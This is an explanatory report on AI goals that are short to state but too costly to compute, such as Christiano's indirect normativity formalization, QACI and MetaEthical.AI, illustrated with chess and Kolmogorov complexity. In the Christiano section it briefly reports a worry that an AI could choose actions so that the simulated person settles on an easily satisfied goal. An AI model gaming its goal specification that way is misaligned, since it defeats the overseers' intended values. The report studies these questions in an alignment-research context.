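# Goals that are short to state but too costly to evaluate

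## How can a goal be short to state and yet too costly to evaluate?

Some goals can be written down in a line or two but would take more computation to evaluate than anyone could perform. Several proposed goals for an artificial intelligence are like this. A short piece of mathematics refers to something in the world, such as what a particular person would decide after long reflection, and the AI's task is to act on that decision. Chess is a familiar example of the difficulty.

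Given the rules of chess, one line defines a goal for White: make a move after which White wins under perfect play. The goal is exact because chess has no dice or hidden cards and the rules force every game to end, so under perfect play each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, compared this fact to an existence theorem, since the answer exists but nobody knows a practical way to find it. The obvious method is to list every possible line of play to its end, then work backwards from the final positions. Shannon counted about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 continuations for each pair of moves. With about 40 pairs in a game, there are 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He estimated that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, but his own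 figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

Many of those lines pass through the same positions, so a table of positions would be smaller. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) estimates the figure in the title by drawing two million random samples from a larger set that contains every legal position and checking what share of them could arise in a real game. Chess programmers build such tables, called tablebases, for endings with few pieces. They fill them in backwards from checkmate, so that a program can play perfectly by looking up each position. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces. Lichess, a free chess server, announced in *Op1* that its new tables cover 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions and take up 63 TiB, and that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". A game starts with 32 pieces, and chess as a whole has about 10³⁰ times as many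 positions as the new tables hold.

Programs can still play well by using estimates. Shannon's plan was to score a position by adding up material (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The machine looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move whose worst outcome scores best. Engines that combine search with estimates have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. Where tablebases supply exact answers, we can measure how much playing strength is lost by using estimates instead. The forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) contains a test of 50,000 fast games in which the engine Stockfish, playing without six-piece tables, finished 1.26 Elo points (the scale of chess ratings) below Stockfish with them, a difference within the margin of error of 1.46. Both copies used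 estimates in the opening and middlegame, though, so the test doesn't measure how far either was from perfect play before the ending.

### Specifications, pointers and referents

A goal's *specification* is the text, formula or program that defines it, and its *referent* is what the specification picks out. For the chess goal, the referent in a given position is the winning move, or the set of winning moves. A referent can be definite even if nobody knows what it is. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move at move 66, a bishop move to the corner. The rules of chess determined this, but according to Lichess, about thirty years passed before anyone could establish it convincingly.

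A *value pointer* specifies what is good by referring to something in the world that settles the question, usually a person's considered judgement, rather than by listing good things. An example is "bring about what Alice would choose after ten years of careful thought". *Resolving* the pointer means working out what it refers to and what that implies for the choice at hand. The *intended referent* is what the person who wrote the pointer had in mind. The words may pick out something else, such as a different Alice, or the right Alice after ten years of isolation that drove her mad.

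People want goals of this form because human values are hard to list. Most people care about health, honesty, friendship, fairness and much else, weigh these differently from case to case, and have no settled view about situations nobody has met yet. Any list will leave things out, and a capable machine that pursued the list would treat whatever was left out as worthless. Shannon's chess formula has the same weakness. Shannon thought that its terms had only a kind of statistical validity, that probably any chess principle had counterexamples, and that many more terms belonged in the sum. The one-line goal leaves nothing out, because it names what the terms approximate. A pointer to someone's considered judgement would likewise cover cases that the people who wrote it never thought of. But it would take more computation to evaluate than a list, and the result would be only as good as that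 judgement.

### Length and running time

The *description length* of an object, such as a file or a string of digits, is the length in bits of a program that prints it. The shortest such length is the object's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K:

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p ranges over programs, and |p| is the length of p. A different choice of U changes K by at most a constant, because any general-purpose computer can simulate any other when given the right prefix. K does not depend on a program's *running time*, which is the number of elementary steps the program takes before it gives its output.

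A program's length and running time vary independently. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett compares a loop that prints zeros with a program that computes π, discards the first million digits and prints the next million. Both fit on a line or two, but the second does far more work for each digit it prints. Changing it to discard the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits adds only a few characters, but its running time, by every known method, is then beyond any physical computer. A longer program can also be faster. One that stores the second million digits of π verbatim and copies them out is over three million bits long, but runs about as fast as the zero loop.

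An extreme case is a program that simulates the entire universe. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, puts the universe's Kolmogorov complexity at 500 bits, or however many it takes to write down the true laws of physics. The figure is a guess, but the contrast between a short program and a vast computation would hold even if it were far off. A page of equations could be enough to specify a computation of every event that ever happens. Whether such a program counts as simple depends on whether the measure includes running time as well as length, as Levin complexity and speed priors do.

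### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, introduced *logical depth*, the standard term for the property of being short to describe but slow to produce. *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (Bennett, 2018) explains the simplest version, in which an object's depth is the running time of its shortest program. A string of a million zeros is shallow because the short loop that prints it runs quickly. A typical sequence of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself will produce it, and copying the sequence is quick. The second million digits of π may be deep, but nobody has proved it, because an undiscovered short program might produce them quickly. Depth also differs from age, since an old rock is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history.

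The simplest version is fragile. An object's shortest program might be absurdly slow while another, a few bits longer, is quick, and it would be odd to call the object deep on the strength of those few bits. Bennett's full definition therefore allows some slack:

D_s(x) = min{ T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p*| < s }

T(p) is the running time of p, and p* is the shortest program that prints p. The depth of x at significance s is thus the least time in which any program p can produce x, excluding programs that are at least s bits longer than their p*. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) uses a close variant that admits any program up to b bits longer than the shortest one for x. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) prove that for one infinite sequence of strings, at suitable values of b, depth grows faster than any computable function,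 but the growth becomes computable if b is one bit larger.

Depth is a property of outputs, and a specification is an input. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, calls an input *ambitious* if it starts a computer on a long computation that eventually ends. An ambitious text contains no evidence that anyone has done the computation, and it may itself be shallow. The specifications discussed here are ambitious in this sense, and what they define may or may not be deep. A complete table of chess values is plausibly deep, because the rules plus the backward-working procedure make a short program for it, but every known short program for the table is slow. The value of the starting position is not deep, because it is one word, perhaps "draw", which a tiny program can print at once; the long computation is needed only to find out which word to print.

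When a goal is called too costly to evaluate, this nearly always means that known methods would take too much computation. Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, has a tree of moves and replies just as chess does. A player could search it to the end, but a simple rule makes that unnecessary. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is in a losing position. Shannon thought chess would probably never yield such a rule, because its own rules are so arbitrary and complicated, but he did not prove this. Bennett lists the lack of good lower bounds on computing time as one weakness of logical depth as a measure. The claim that a particular goal has no shortcut is therefore usually a conjecture, though sometimes a very safe one.

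### Costly, computable in the limit, uncomputable

People often run together three ways in which a goal can resist computation.

A goal is *costly but finite* when the procedure in its specification ends after a definite number of steps, but there are too many steps to carry out. Chess is the standard example. A finite number of steps can still be extremely large. Antunes and colleagues show that the running time of the shortest programs for their sequence of strings grows faster than any computable function, even though each program halts.

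K is *computable in the limit*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually stops changing at the right answer, without any signal that it has stopped. It can estimate K(x) by running all possible programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length can only fall, and at some point it reaches the true value. Nobody can in general tell when, because a shorter program might still be running and could still print x. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) points out that such a program might take arbitrarily long to run.

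For some questions, no method of guessing and revising settles on the right answer in every case. One example is whether a given program halts on every possible input. Many authors also call K *uncomputable*, since no program takes x, prints K(x) and halts in every case. If limit-computable questions are labeled separately, "uncomputable" covers only the harder ones. All three labels apply to families of questions. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially computable, because either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct program for it.

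The rest of this report covers goals that take a finite but impractical amount of computation to evaluate. Unlike in the other cases, a faster machine or a better algorithm extends the range of exact answers, as when tablebases grew from seven-piece positions to include some with eight. This matters for acting on estimates, because we can check those within that range against the exact answers. If a quantity is computable only in the limit, a correct guess may never be confirmed.

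### Where the cost falls

The cost of a value pointer has three parts. An example of a pointer in chess is "play the move that the reigning world champion would choose after studying this position for a year".

The first difficulty is the work needed to find what the goal refers to. A human reader can look up who the champion is. A program that has only a mathematical description of the champion, such as a set of physical laws and a rule for recognising one person among everything those laws produce, would have to search for the champion. Following that description literally could mean simulating a universe.

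Evaluating the goal also requires running the process that the referent has to carry out, in this case a year of study. The program might simulate the champion for a year, or, if the champion agreed, someone could wait while the champion studied. Waiting is not an option when the pointer refers to a thousand years of thought, or to what a person would have said in circumstances that never arose.

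The last part is the computation needed to predict how an action affects the result. The chess example doesn't require this, because the champion's verdict is itself a move. But if the goal were "bring about the kind of world that the champion would approve of after a year's reflection", an AI that had the full verdict would still have to forecast which of its actions leads to such a world. An AI with the plain goal of eradicating malaria would also have to make such forecasts, so this part is not unique to pointers.

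Solving one part of the problem can leave the others unsolved. With a detailed scan of the champion's brain, an AI could skip most of the search, but it would still have to work out the results of the year of study. A transcript of the year's conclusions would let it skip both, leaving only the forecasting. An objection can also apply to just one part. "It would have to simulate the universe to find one person" is an objection to the search. An AI that had the person in front of it might avoid that objection and still be unable to work out what the person would say after a thousand years of reflection.

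## Which goals of this kind have been written down?

In 2012 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a goal much like the example of a person who reflects for a thousand years. In his version, a simulated person thinks for as long as they need to, and the AI pursues whatever they conclude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Later authors have written more detailed versions, which differ considerably in where the heavy computation occurs.

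### A person with a very powerful computer

Christiano's goal starts from a mathematical model of one human brain, detailed enough to run as a program. The definition puts this simulated person in a simulated environment with plenty of time and a very powerful computer. The person thinks, runs whatever calculations seem useful, and eventually outputs a utility, the quantity that the AI tries to maximize. Christiano chose this arrangement partly because people who expect a catastrophe soon can't finish moral philosophy before it happens, but they can define a goal in terms of someone who has time to do it.

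Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, specified a goal precisely but did not recommend building an AI to pursue it. He wrote that the proposal was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling an AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and not obviously cause terrible consequences, a bar he called "not terrible".

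*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post by a reader of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), compares the definition to the sentence "let n be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". The sentence defines n exactly, but nobody can count that far. The analogy somewhat understates the difficulty of evaluating the proposal's definition. Mathematicians have a simple formula for the approximate number of primes below any limit, with an error of only about one part in 10³⁰ at this size, but nobody has a formula for what people would conclude after centuries of thought.

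The blog post describes the person's output as a utility function, which would assign a score to each state of the world. In Christiano's construction, the output is a single number. The definition is a program that takes no input, so its result doesn't depend on what happens in the real world.

The AI's goal is to raise a number that is already fixed, but its behavior is still connected to that number because the simulated person has enough computing power to work out what the AI does. Suppose the person simulates many possible universes, finds one that contains an AI with this goal, and decides to output a high number if that AI behaves well. The real AI can't change the calculation, but it can reason that the person's simulation of it will choose as it does, just as two calculators of the same design show the same answer to the same sum. If it behaves well, it can expect the number to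 be high.

Early critics worried that if the AI's choice affects what the simulated person outputs, the AI might choose in a way that leads the person to a definition that is easy to satisfy. The reply was that the AI has no such influence over a person who ignores it, and that the person could put off simulating the AI until they understood how to do so safely. This seems right, but it relies on the simulated person to judge when they understand enough.

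How hard it is to find the person depends on how the definition supplies the brain model. A definition that included a complete brain scan would require no search, but it would be at least as long as the compressed scan. Nobody can make such a scan yet, and a shorter definition that identifies the person in some other way may require an enormous search.

The reflection takes far more computation than simulating one brain for a few centuries, because the simulated computer's work has to be computed too. If the person uses that computer to simulate universes, evaluating the goal means simulating those universes, even if getting the brain scan took no effort. The evaluation is sure to end only if the definition limits the number of steps. It also includes much of the forecasting, since the person has to work out what the AI's actions lead to before rating them.

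Anyone writing the definition out in full would have to decide what the model includes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But empathy seems to rest partly on the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, so perhaps the model should feel hunger but never make decisions while hungry. The post's author thinks best on a walk or face down on a couch, so a model of that person may need legs and a couch. Whoever writes the definition would also have to decide how long the simulation runs, and hardly anyone has moral intuitions about that. The post concludes that the proposal hides ethical decisions inside technical ones.

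Each complete set of these decisions gives an exact definition with its own result, so the decisions don't make the goal vague. The objection holds to the extent that the results differ. The post's author allows that they might not, because people who reflect for long enough could all reach the same conclusions, but doesn't think this likely enough to stake the future on. Nobody can check directly whether the results differ, since that would mean evaluating at least two of the definitions.

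### A file in a simulated universe

Tamsin Leake's formal goal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), replaces the centuries of reflection with a short stretch of actual history. In a real event that happens only once, someone at a computer receives a file, the question, and later saves another file, the answer. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if the file had contained a different question, such as "return a good scoring of actions". Leake and Persson, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Leake explains the same plan in a companion dialogue between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*.

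An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, shows one reason not to take the simpler route of asking the person the second question directly. In that version, the person considers one possible action under one hypothesis about the world at a time, which adds up to far more questions than anybody could answer in a lifetime. Each hypothetical run restarts the person from the same moment, so they answer only one question per run.

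A literal evaluation of QACI starts from the possible initial states of a universe, long before any person or computer exists. Leake and Persson represent these states as starting tapes for a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum algorithm. A state of the world consists of the marks on the tape, the position of the head that reads them, and the machine's internal state. Because the machine is universal, some starting tape contains a program for our own physics, but the evaluation also covers the tapes that don't.

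The machine then runs forward, and each later state of the world receives a weight that falls quadratically with the number of steps, so a state that takes twice as long to reach gets roughly a quarter as much. If the weight fell exponentially, a universe as old as ours would have practically none left by the time it contained people.

One of these histories contains the computer that held the question file. To find the file, the evaluation tries pairs of programs. The first program, the decoder, splits a state of the world into a file and everything else, and the second puts the two back together. A pair has located the question file if the decoder returns exactly the bits of the question and the second program then restores the original state. The second program can also insert a different file of the same length, which gives the state of a world where the question was different. Simpler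 pairs carry more weight, and Leake and Persson also penalise the programs' running time. They do not penalise the size of "everything else", which has to hold the rest of the universe.

A question file alone might turn up in the wrong place, so the definition uses two much larger files as landmarks. Leake and Persson call these larger files observations, and suggest filling them with a full explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a dump of Wikipedia and a copy of a language model. The team would produce one before the question file and the other after it, but before starting the AI. The evaluation counts only histories in which the question comes before the second observation. The searches can also share a hint, whose length counts only once, such as a description of how to read one particular laptop's memory out of the physics. Each search then only has to add a date and a range of memory.

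Once the file is located, the procedure replaces it with the new question, padded with zeros to the right length, and runs the altered world forward. The person opens the file, thinks about the new question and saves an answer. Another search finds the answer in the altered world's future by looking for a file with a signature, a string of bits that the AI should be unable to compute. An interpreter then reads the answer as mathematics. If it is a valid formula for scoring actions, it counts towards the result.

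With most of the detail left out, the score of an action a is

S(a) = Σₕ P(h) · Σᵣ Qₕ(r) · r(a)

Here h is a hypothesis about how the universe began and where in its history the files are, and P(h) is its weight. Each r is a possible answer to the new question, Qₕ(r) is the share of weight r receives if h is true, and r(a) is the score r gives the action a when r is read as a formula. For each h, the shares add to 1, so that a hypothesis doesn't lose influence just because its answer file is hard to find. Leake and Persson aren't sure that averaging is the right way to combine the scores. They also consider a bargaining rule, which might make it harder for one scoring function to gain by threatening the others.

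The AI's only task is to output one action that it guesses will score well. The team then carries out that action, which might be a single Linux command. Leake expects that the action would almost certainly build and launch a better AI.

Nearly all the computation needed to evaluate QACI would go into finding the person. Evaluating it literally would mean simulating the history of every universe that the machine can run and testing pairs of programs on the states in each one. One of Leake's characters points out that, put in these terms, even a question about what somebody in the room is thinking "asks to compute the entire history of the universe" up to that person. Leake plans for the AI to guess the result.

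The reflection takes little computation by comparison, because it lasts only from the question to the answer. That might change, because Leake and Persson let the answer use various values from the surrounding calculation. If these include the function that puts questions to the person, one answer could lead to further questions, and those could lead to more.

Christiano's simulated person outputs a number, and the AI has to work out how its choice affects that number. QACI makes the dependence explicit because its answer is a function that takes the action as an argument. The function itself is fixed. Leake specifies a program that ignores all input, so the AI can't influence what the program would return. With QACI, the AI doesn't have to forecast the outcomes of its actions separately. The person who writes the formula has to connect actions with outcomes instead.

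Leake and Persson considered asking for a utility function over worlds instead and saw no advantage in it. Christiano was less sure about a similar choice. In *Indirect decision theory*, he thought that maximising the expected utility of worlds might be a very useful principle for organising a system, and that if so, it wasn't clear scoring actions would be a satisfactory substitute.

In the earlier sketch, the author worried that the person might not know how to put a meaningful number on a single action, and suggested showing them two actions and asking which was better. If the person makes the same choice when the two actions swap places, that is some evidence of a real preference. Another worry is that decoders that work in the actual world may return garbage in an altered one. If enough of them do, the garbage could drown out the real answers.

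The sum in QACI as written has infinitely many terms, whereas solving chess would take a very large but finite amount of computation. The sketch describes its version as "highly uncomputable". Capping the length and running time of every program would make the sum finite, though still far too large to evaluate. It would also exclude every hypothesis above the cap, possibly including the true one.

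### Values read from a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is a program that computes people's values from their brains. It involves no question, answer or scene of reflection. In the abstract of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. This lets Ku set the engineering aside and concentrate on two philosophical problems: what makes a brain state mean something, and what makes a value the right one to act on.

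The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements. This gives the syntax of the brain's mental content, meaning its internal symbols and how they combine. The program then works out what the symbols refer to. It maps each brain to the values that its rational self would have, and expresses those values in terms of events in the world. If someone cares about pain, for example, the output must identify the events that their concept of pain covers.

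The code takes the causal models as parameters. Ku has usually imagined an oracle supplying a model of the actual world and its brains, but thinks whole-brain emulations would probably be enough. Taking the models as given assumes away the computation needed to find the people. Ku's program receives as input a complete low-level model of the world, which is roughly what a literal evaluation of QACI would spend its time computing.

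The remaining work is mostly interpretation. The program has to compare a brain with the decision algorithms it might implement and then work out what an idealised version of the brain's algorithm would value. Christiano and Leake avoid this work because they need only the person's outputs, not a theory of what goes on inside the person's head. Forecasting again poses no difficulty by assumption, since an AI with a full causal model and unlimited computation could trace the consequences of every action.

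Ku has invited critics to name any function in the code that nobody knows how to compute. This is a reasonable test of whether the definition is complete, as long as knowing how to compute a function means having a procedure for it, however long that procedure would take to run. Writing the goal as code also made ordinary mistakes visible. The utility functions in the first version ranked only outcomes, and after a reader's comment Ku agreed that they should rank gambles between outcomes.

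A mistake in the underlying philosophy would be harder to fix. Ku's theory of meaning and value is built into the program, and if it is wrong, more computation won't correct it. A person in Christiano's simulated environment could notice a philosophical error and change their mind. One reader who put questions to Ku liked Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. They also doubted that people's "fundamental norms" settle their moral views, because those views seem to depend so much on surroundings and on competition for status. Someone competing for status may want to freeze their present views and forbid further reflection, and it isn't obvious what Ku's program should take that person's values to be.

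### Depth as a goal

The goals so far all depend on human values or judgement in some form. An exception is a proposal on the forum LessWrong to give a superintelligence the objective of logical depth relative to human history. This is usually understood as the time short programs take to produce an object when they are given a record of human history as input, so that only the additional computation counts.

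To evaluate this goal, an AI must be given the record, but it doesn't have to search for a person or simulate anyone's thoughts. Measuring depth is the difficult part. Bennett's definition refers to the shortest program for an object, and the length of that program is computable only in the limit, so in general an AI could never confirm that it had measured an object's depth correctly. It is also unclear why depth should match what people care about. A long and intricate computation that starts from human history could be deep whether or not it was good for anyone.

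### A pointer in ordinary language

Researchers still have a use for definitions that nobody could run. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to analyse an AI model's weights to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, so that developers don't have to wait for bad behaviour to turn up in tests. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. This requires a definition of good behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher speaking only for himself asks for a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and says that "even a slow and impractical one" would do.

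The same researcher doesn't supply such a function. He thinks the best current plans combine deference to the user's actual future self with deference to the model's guess about an idealised one. In the modest version he finds most plausible, the AI would help the user stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and would leave the hard questions to the person the user later becomes. This is a value pointer in ordinary language, without an evaluation procedure. For instance, it doesn't specify which of the user's possible future selves has authority, or after what experiences.

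This goal avoids much of the computation. The user is already at the keyboard, so the AI doesn't have to search a universe to find them. For questions that can wait, the user reflects in real time, and the AI doesn't have to compute the reflection. Most of the difficulty shifts to predicting which actions the user will eventually judge to have made the world better, without counting actions that merely influence the user to judge it favourably. The researcher calls telling these apart a real technical problem, and he considers the most neglected part of ARC's agenda to be the whole question of what to align an AI to.

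## Why might the shortest definition of a human begin with the whole universe?

A mathematical definition of a person has to describe them well enough to single them out, whereas ordinary language can simply point to them. One way to do this without a brain scan is to search for the simplest program that fits the evidence. Christiano's 2012 goal took this approach. In a reply on the forum page *What is paul-boxing?*, he explains that one of its two big ideas was to put a human in a box, observe the inputs and outputs, and use "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". By then, he thought other ideas had mostly superseded this one.

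The simplest model that fits a person's behaviour might be a model of the whole universe rather than of a brain. Christiano (2011) argued in *Hazards for formal specifications*, a few months before publishing the goal, that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour will consist mostly of that description. The program simulates physics from the beginning and then reads off what the person does. Anyone who searched for the shortest description of the person would find a description of the universe and learn nothing about the person in particular.

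A program that replays history contains only the questions a person actually received, whereas a model of their brain can also supply their answers to new ones. Unlimited computing power would not remove this limitation. To get an answer to a new question, somebody has to change the simulated world and run it forward again, which is why QACI includes a program that inserts a new file.

### A larger simulation can have a shorter program

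*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay about prediction with short programs, describes several programs that could predict what someone types next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another simulates all of Earth, and another simulates the universe from the beginning of time. Each takes far more computation than the one before, but the last may well be the shortest, because it needs only the laws of physics, a starting state and directions for finding the person. The first has to contain a description of the person's brain and the room around it, and the second would need data on about 10⁵⁰ atoms if it stored its starting point atom by atom.

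*Complexity and Intelligence* draws the same odd conclusion about planets. A program that prints only Earth has to be longer than one that prints the entire universe, because it must contain Earth's location as well as the laws of physics.

Short rules can produce an intricate world, which the argument requires. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives Conway's Game of Life as an example. In it, the cells of a grid turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules fit in a sentence or two, but the patterns can be very complex. For our own universe, *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios* compares a program that stores the position of every particle at every moment with a much shorter one that states the laws of physics. The success of physics is good evidence that a program of the shorter kind exists, though nobody has a complete one.

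### Counting the bits

Most of the figures in this comparison are assumptions. Suppose a usable image of a brain has to record the strength of every synapse (a junction between nerve cells), there are 10¹⁴ synapses, and 5 bits are enough for each. The image then takes 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 62 terabytes, slightly less than Lichess's new tables for eight-piece chess endings. Recording which cells each synapse connects would make the image several times larger, and compression would make it smaller.

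The address is much shorter. If the observable universe is a sphere 93 billion light years across, its volume is about 3.6 × 10⁸³ litres. Giving every one-litre cell its own number takes log₂(3.6 × 10⁸³), or about 280 bits. A brain is slightly larger than a litre, so the program would read a few neighbouring cells as well. The universe is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so numbering the seconds takes about 60 more bits.

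| Part of the definition | Length in bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting state | 500 | Yudkowsky's guess for the laws; assumes that the starting state adds almost nothing |
| Place | 280 | One-litre cell in the observable universe |
| Time | 60 | One-second slot since the Big Bang |
| Decoder | 1,000,000 | Assumes a program of 125 kilobytes |
| **Universe program, total** | **about 1,000,000** | |
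| **Stored brain image** | **500,000,000,000,000** | Assumes 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each |

On these figures, the universe program is about 500 million times shorter than the image. Some of the entries could be badly wrong and the program would still be shorter. Yudkowsky's estimate of 500 bits for the laws is probably too low, since physicists have to measure about 26 constants that no theory explains, and at 20 bits each these alone would take about 520 bits. But the laws could take a million times as many bits as he estimates and still be a million times shorter than the image.

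The address could also be far more precise. Marking a point in space and time at the Planck scale, the smallest at which current physics gives distances and durations a clear meaning, would take only about 820 bits. This count assumes that the program starts with the observable universe, which is by definition centred on us. A program that started with a larger universe would have to find this part of it first, but each tenfold increase in diameter adds only about ten bits.

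The length of the shortest definition also depends on the choice of computer. A machine with our physics built in could run the universe from an instruction a few bits long. Plus' *Is the Universe simple or complex?* reports a related argument by the physicist David Deutsch, that our judgements of simplicity depend on background knowledge, and so ultimately on the laws of physics. This dependence is a good reason to distrust any exact figure for the complexity of the laws. It is a weaker objection to the comparison, because a program that translates between two ordinary computers is far shorter than 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. A machine with somebody's brain image built in would reverse the result, but it would not be an ordinary computer.

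The decoder is the part of the universe program whose length is least certain. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a post about theories of consciousness, similarly divides a model of the world into physics, a "bridge" that turns a region of space and time into observations, and a pointer to the region. According to the post, a bridge from physics to computation may have to describe several layers of interpretation. To read a laptop's memory, a decoder has to get from particles to electrical components, then to logic gates, and then to files. For a brain, it would have to get from atoms to cell membranes to the strengths of synapses. In the post's view, nobody has a settled account of when a physical system counts as carrying out a particular computation, so an estimate of a million bits could be far too low. But the universe program would remain the shorter definition until the decoder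 grew to roughly the size of the brain image, since a decoder that large could simply contain the image and return it wherever it was pointed.

A designer who has a brain scan can still put the scan in the definition. Christiano's argument applies to definitions that choose a program by favoring short ones. Many of them use the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, a probability distribution that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and ignores its running time. If both programs fit the evidence, a length difference of about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits leaves the stored image with practically no weight.

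### Recognising the place without an address

Nobody could write the 340-bit address, because Earth's coordinates are unknown in a simulation that hasn't been run. A definition can instead use a recogniser, a test that only the right place passes. QACI's test is whether the place contains a particular long file.

In a single history, a random file doesn't save any bits. There are about 10¹⁰¹ combinations of cell and second, so even if the program reads each in only one way, a 300-bit pattern would turn up by chance billions of times. A 500-bit pattern would almost certainly occur only where somebody had put it, but it is longer than the address. Still, a file has the advantage that people can produce one without knowing where they are. A recogniser saves bits when a short description fits only the target. "The first place where somebody wrote down a thousand primes" might be shorter than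 340 bits, but it could easily pick out the wrong civilisation.

The recogniser adds search time because the program has to test places until one passes. If each test took 10¹⁵ steps, testing all 10¹⁰¹ places would take 10¹¹⁶ steps, which would add little to the computation needed to simulate the universe.

### How long the program would run

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that cost in 2002. He started from a theorem in quantum mechanics that limits how fast any system can change from one distinguishable state to another. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to all the matter within the distance that light has had time to travel, and multiplied by the age of the universe:

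number of operations ≈ (ρc² · c³t³ / ħ) · t = ρc⁵t⁴ / ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

Here ρ is the average density of matter, about 10⁻²⁷ kg per cubic metre, c is the speed of light, and t is the age of the universe, which he rounds to 10¹⁰ years. Dropping factors of two and π makes little difference at this scale.

Lloyd estimated memory by counting the distinguishable states that the same matter and energy could be in, and got about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can also store information, the figure rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, but he warns that an accurate count needs a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has.

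These figures are upper limits on what the universe can have computed so far, and lower limits on what a quantum computer would need to simulate it directly. Lloyd's deliberately generous estimate is that all human-built computers performed no more than 10³¹ operations in the two years before he wrote. By coincidence, Shannon's count of the possible lines of play in chess is also 10¹²⁰, so a machine that used one operation per line would need as many operations as the universe can have performed in its entire history.

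The time and memory a simulation needs depend heavily on the kind of computer. Lloyd explains that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system made of local interactions, using about as much memory as the system itself and a number of operations proportional to the time simulated. He leaves open how much overhead the known particles and forces would add. A classical computer that tracks the full state of n quantum bits has to store 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 quantum bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the universe could store by Lloyd's estimate that excludes gravity. Some methods save memory by recomputing, but every known general classical method for exact simulation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits. For 10⁹⁰ quantum bits, the number of steps would have about 3 × 10⁸⁹ digits.

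A program that makes a classical computer imitate a quantum one might take a few thousand bits, so the universe program is almost equally short on either machine. Leake and Persson's use of a quantum machine in QACI therefore hardly changes the length of their definition, but it makes a large difference to how much computation it takes to evaluate.

### Quantum chance and the starting state

Christiano's argument assumes a deterministic universe, but quantum events appear random. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the laws are still deterministic because every possible outcome occurs in its own branch. A short program could then generate all the branches, but the directions would have to specify the person's branch. *Complexity and Intelligence* accepts this and says that finding Earth among all the branches would take about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms.

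The digits of π show how this can happen. The second million digits have a short description because their position is a short number. But if π's digits behave like random ones, as they seem to, the position where a particular random string of a million digits first appears will typically be a number about a million digits long. Giving the position then saves nothing over writing out the string.

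Where a person falls between these cases depends on how much of their brain is due to chance. Any exact description of a brain has to include the information that came from chance, whether it starts from the Big Bang or from a scan. If quantum accidents determined a tenth of the information in the brain image, the universe program would need at least 5 × 10¹³ bits to pick out the branch. It would then be at most ten times shorter than the image, instead of 500 million times. Random motion of molecules affects how synapses grow, so a tenth may be too low. The claim that a universe has a vastly shorter description than a brain therefore looks weak when the definition has to reproduce one exact brain.

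A recogniser changes this, because a value pointer doesn't need one exact branch. A file that contains a copy of Wikipedia picks out every branch whose history matches ours as far as Wikipedia records it, including branches that differ only in the paths of some air molecules. The definition then refers to a large group of near-copies of the person, and QACI takes a weighted average of their answers. That seems acceptable if the copies would answer alike, but less so if small chance differences change their answers.

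In a branching universe, though, saving those bits can take an enormous amount of computing time. A quantum computer can simulate all the branches at once, but each reading of the result gives only one branch at random. If the branches that contain the file have a share p of the total weight, finding one takes about 1/p attempts, or about 1/√p with the best known quantum search. Suppose it takes a million lucky coin tosses for a history like ours to produce the file. The recogniser would then save a million bits of directions, but even with that search the simulation would have to run about 10^150,000 times.

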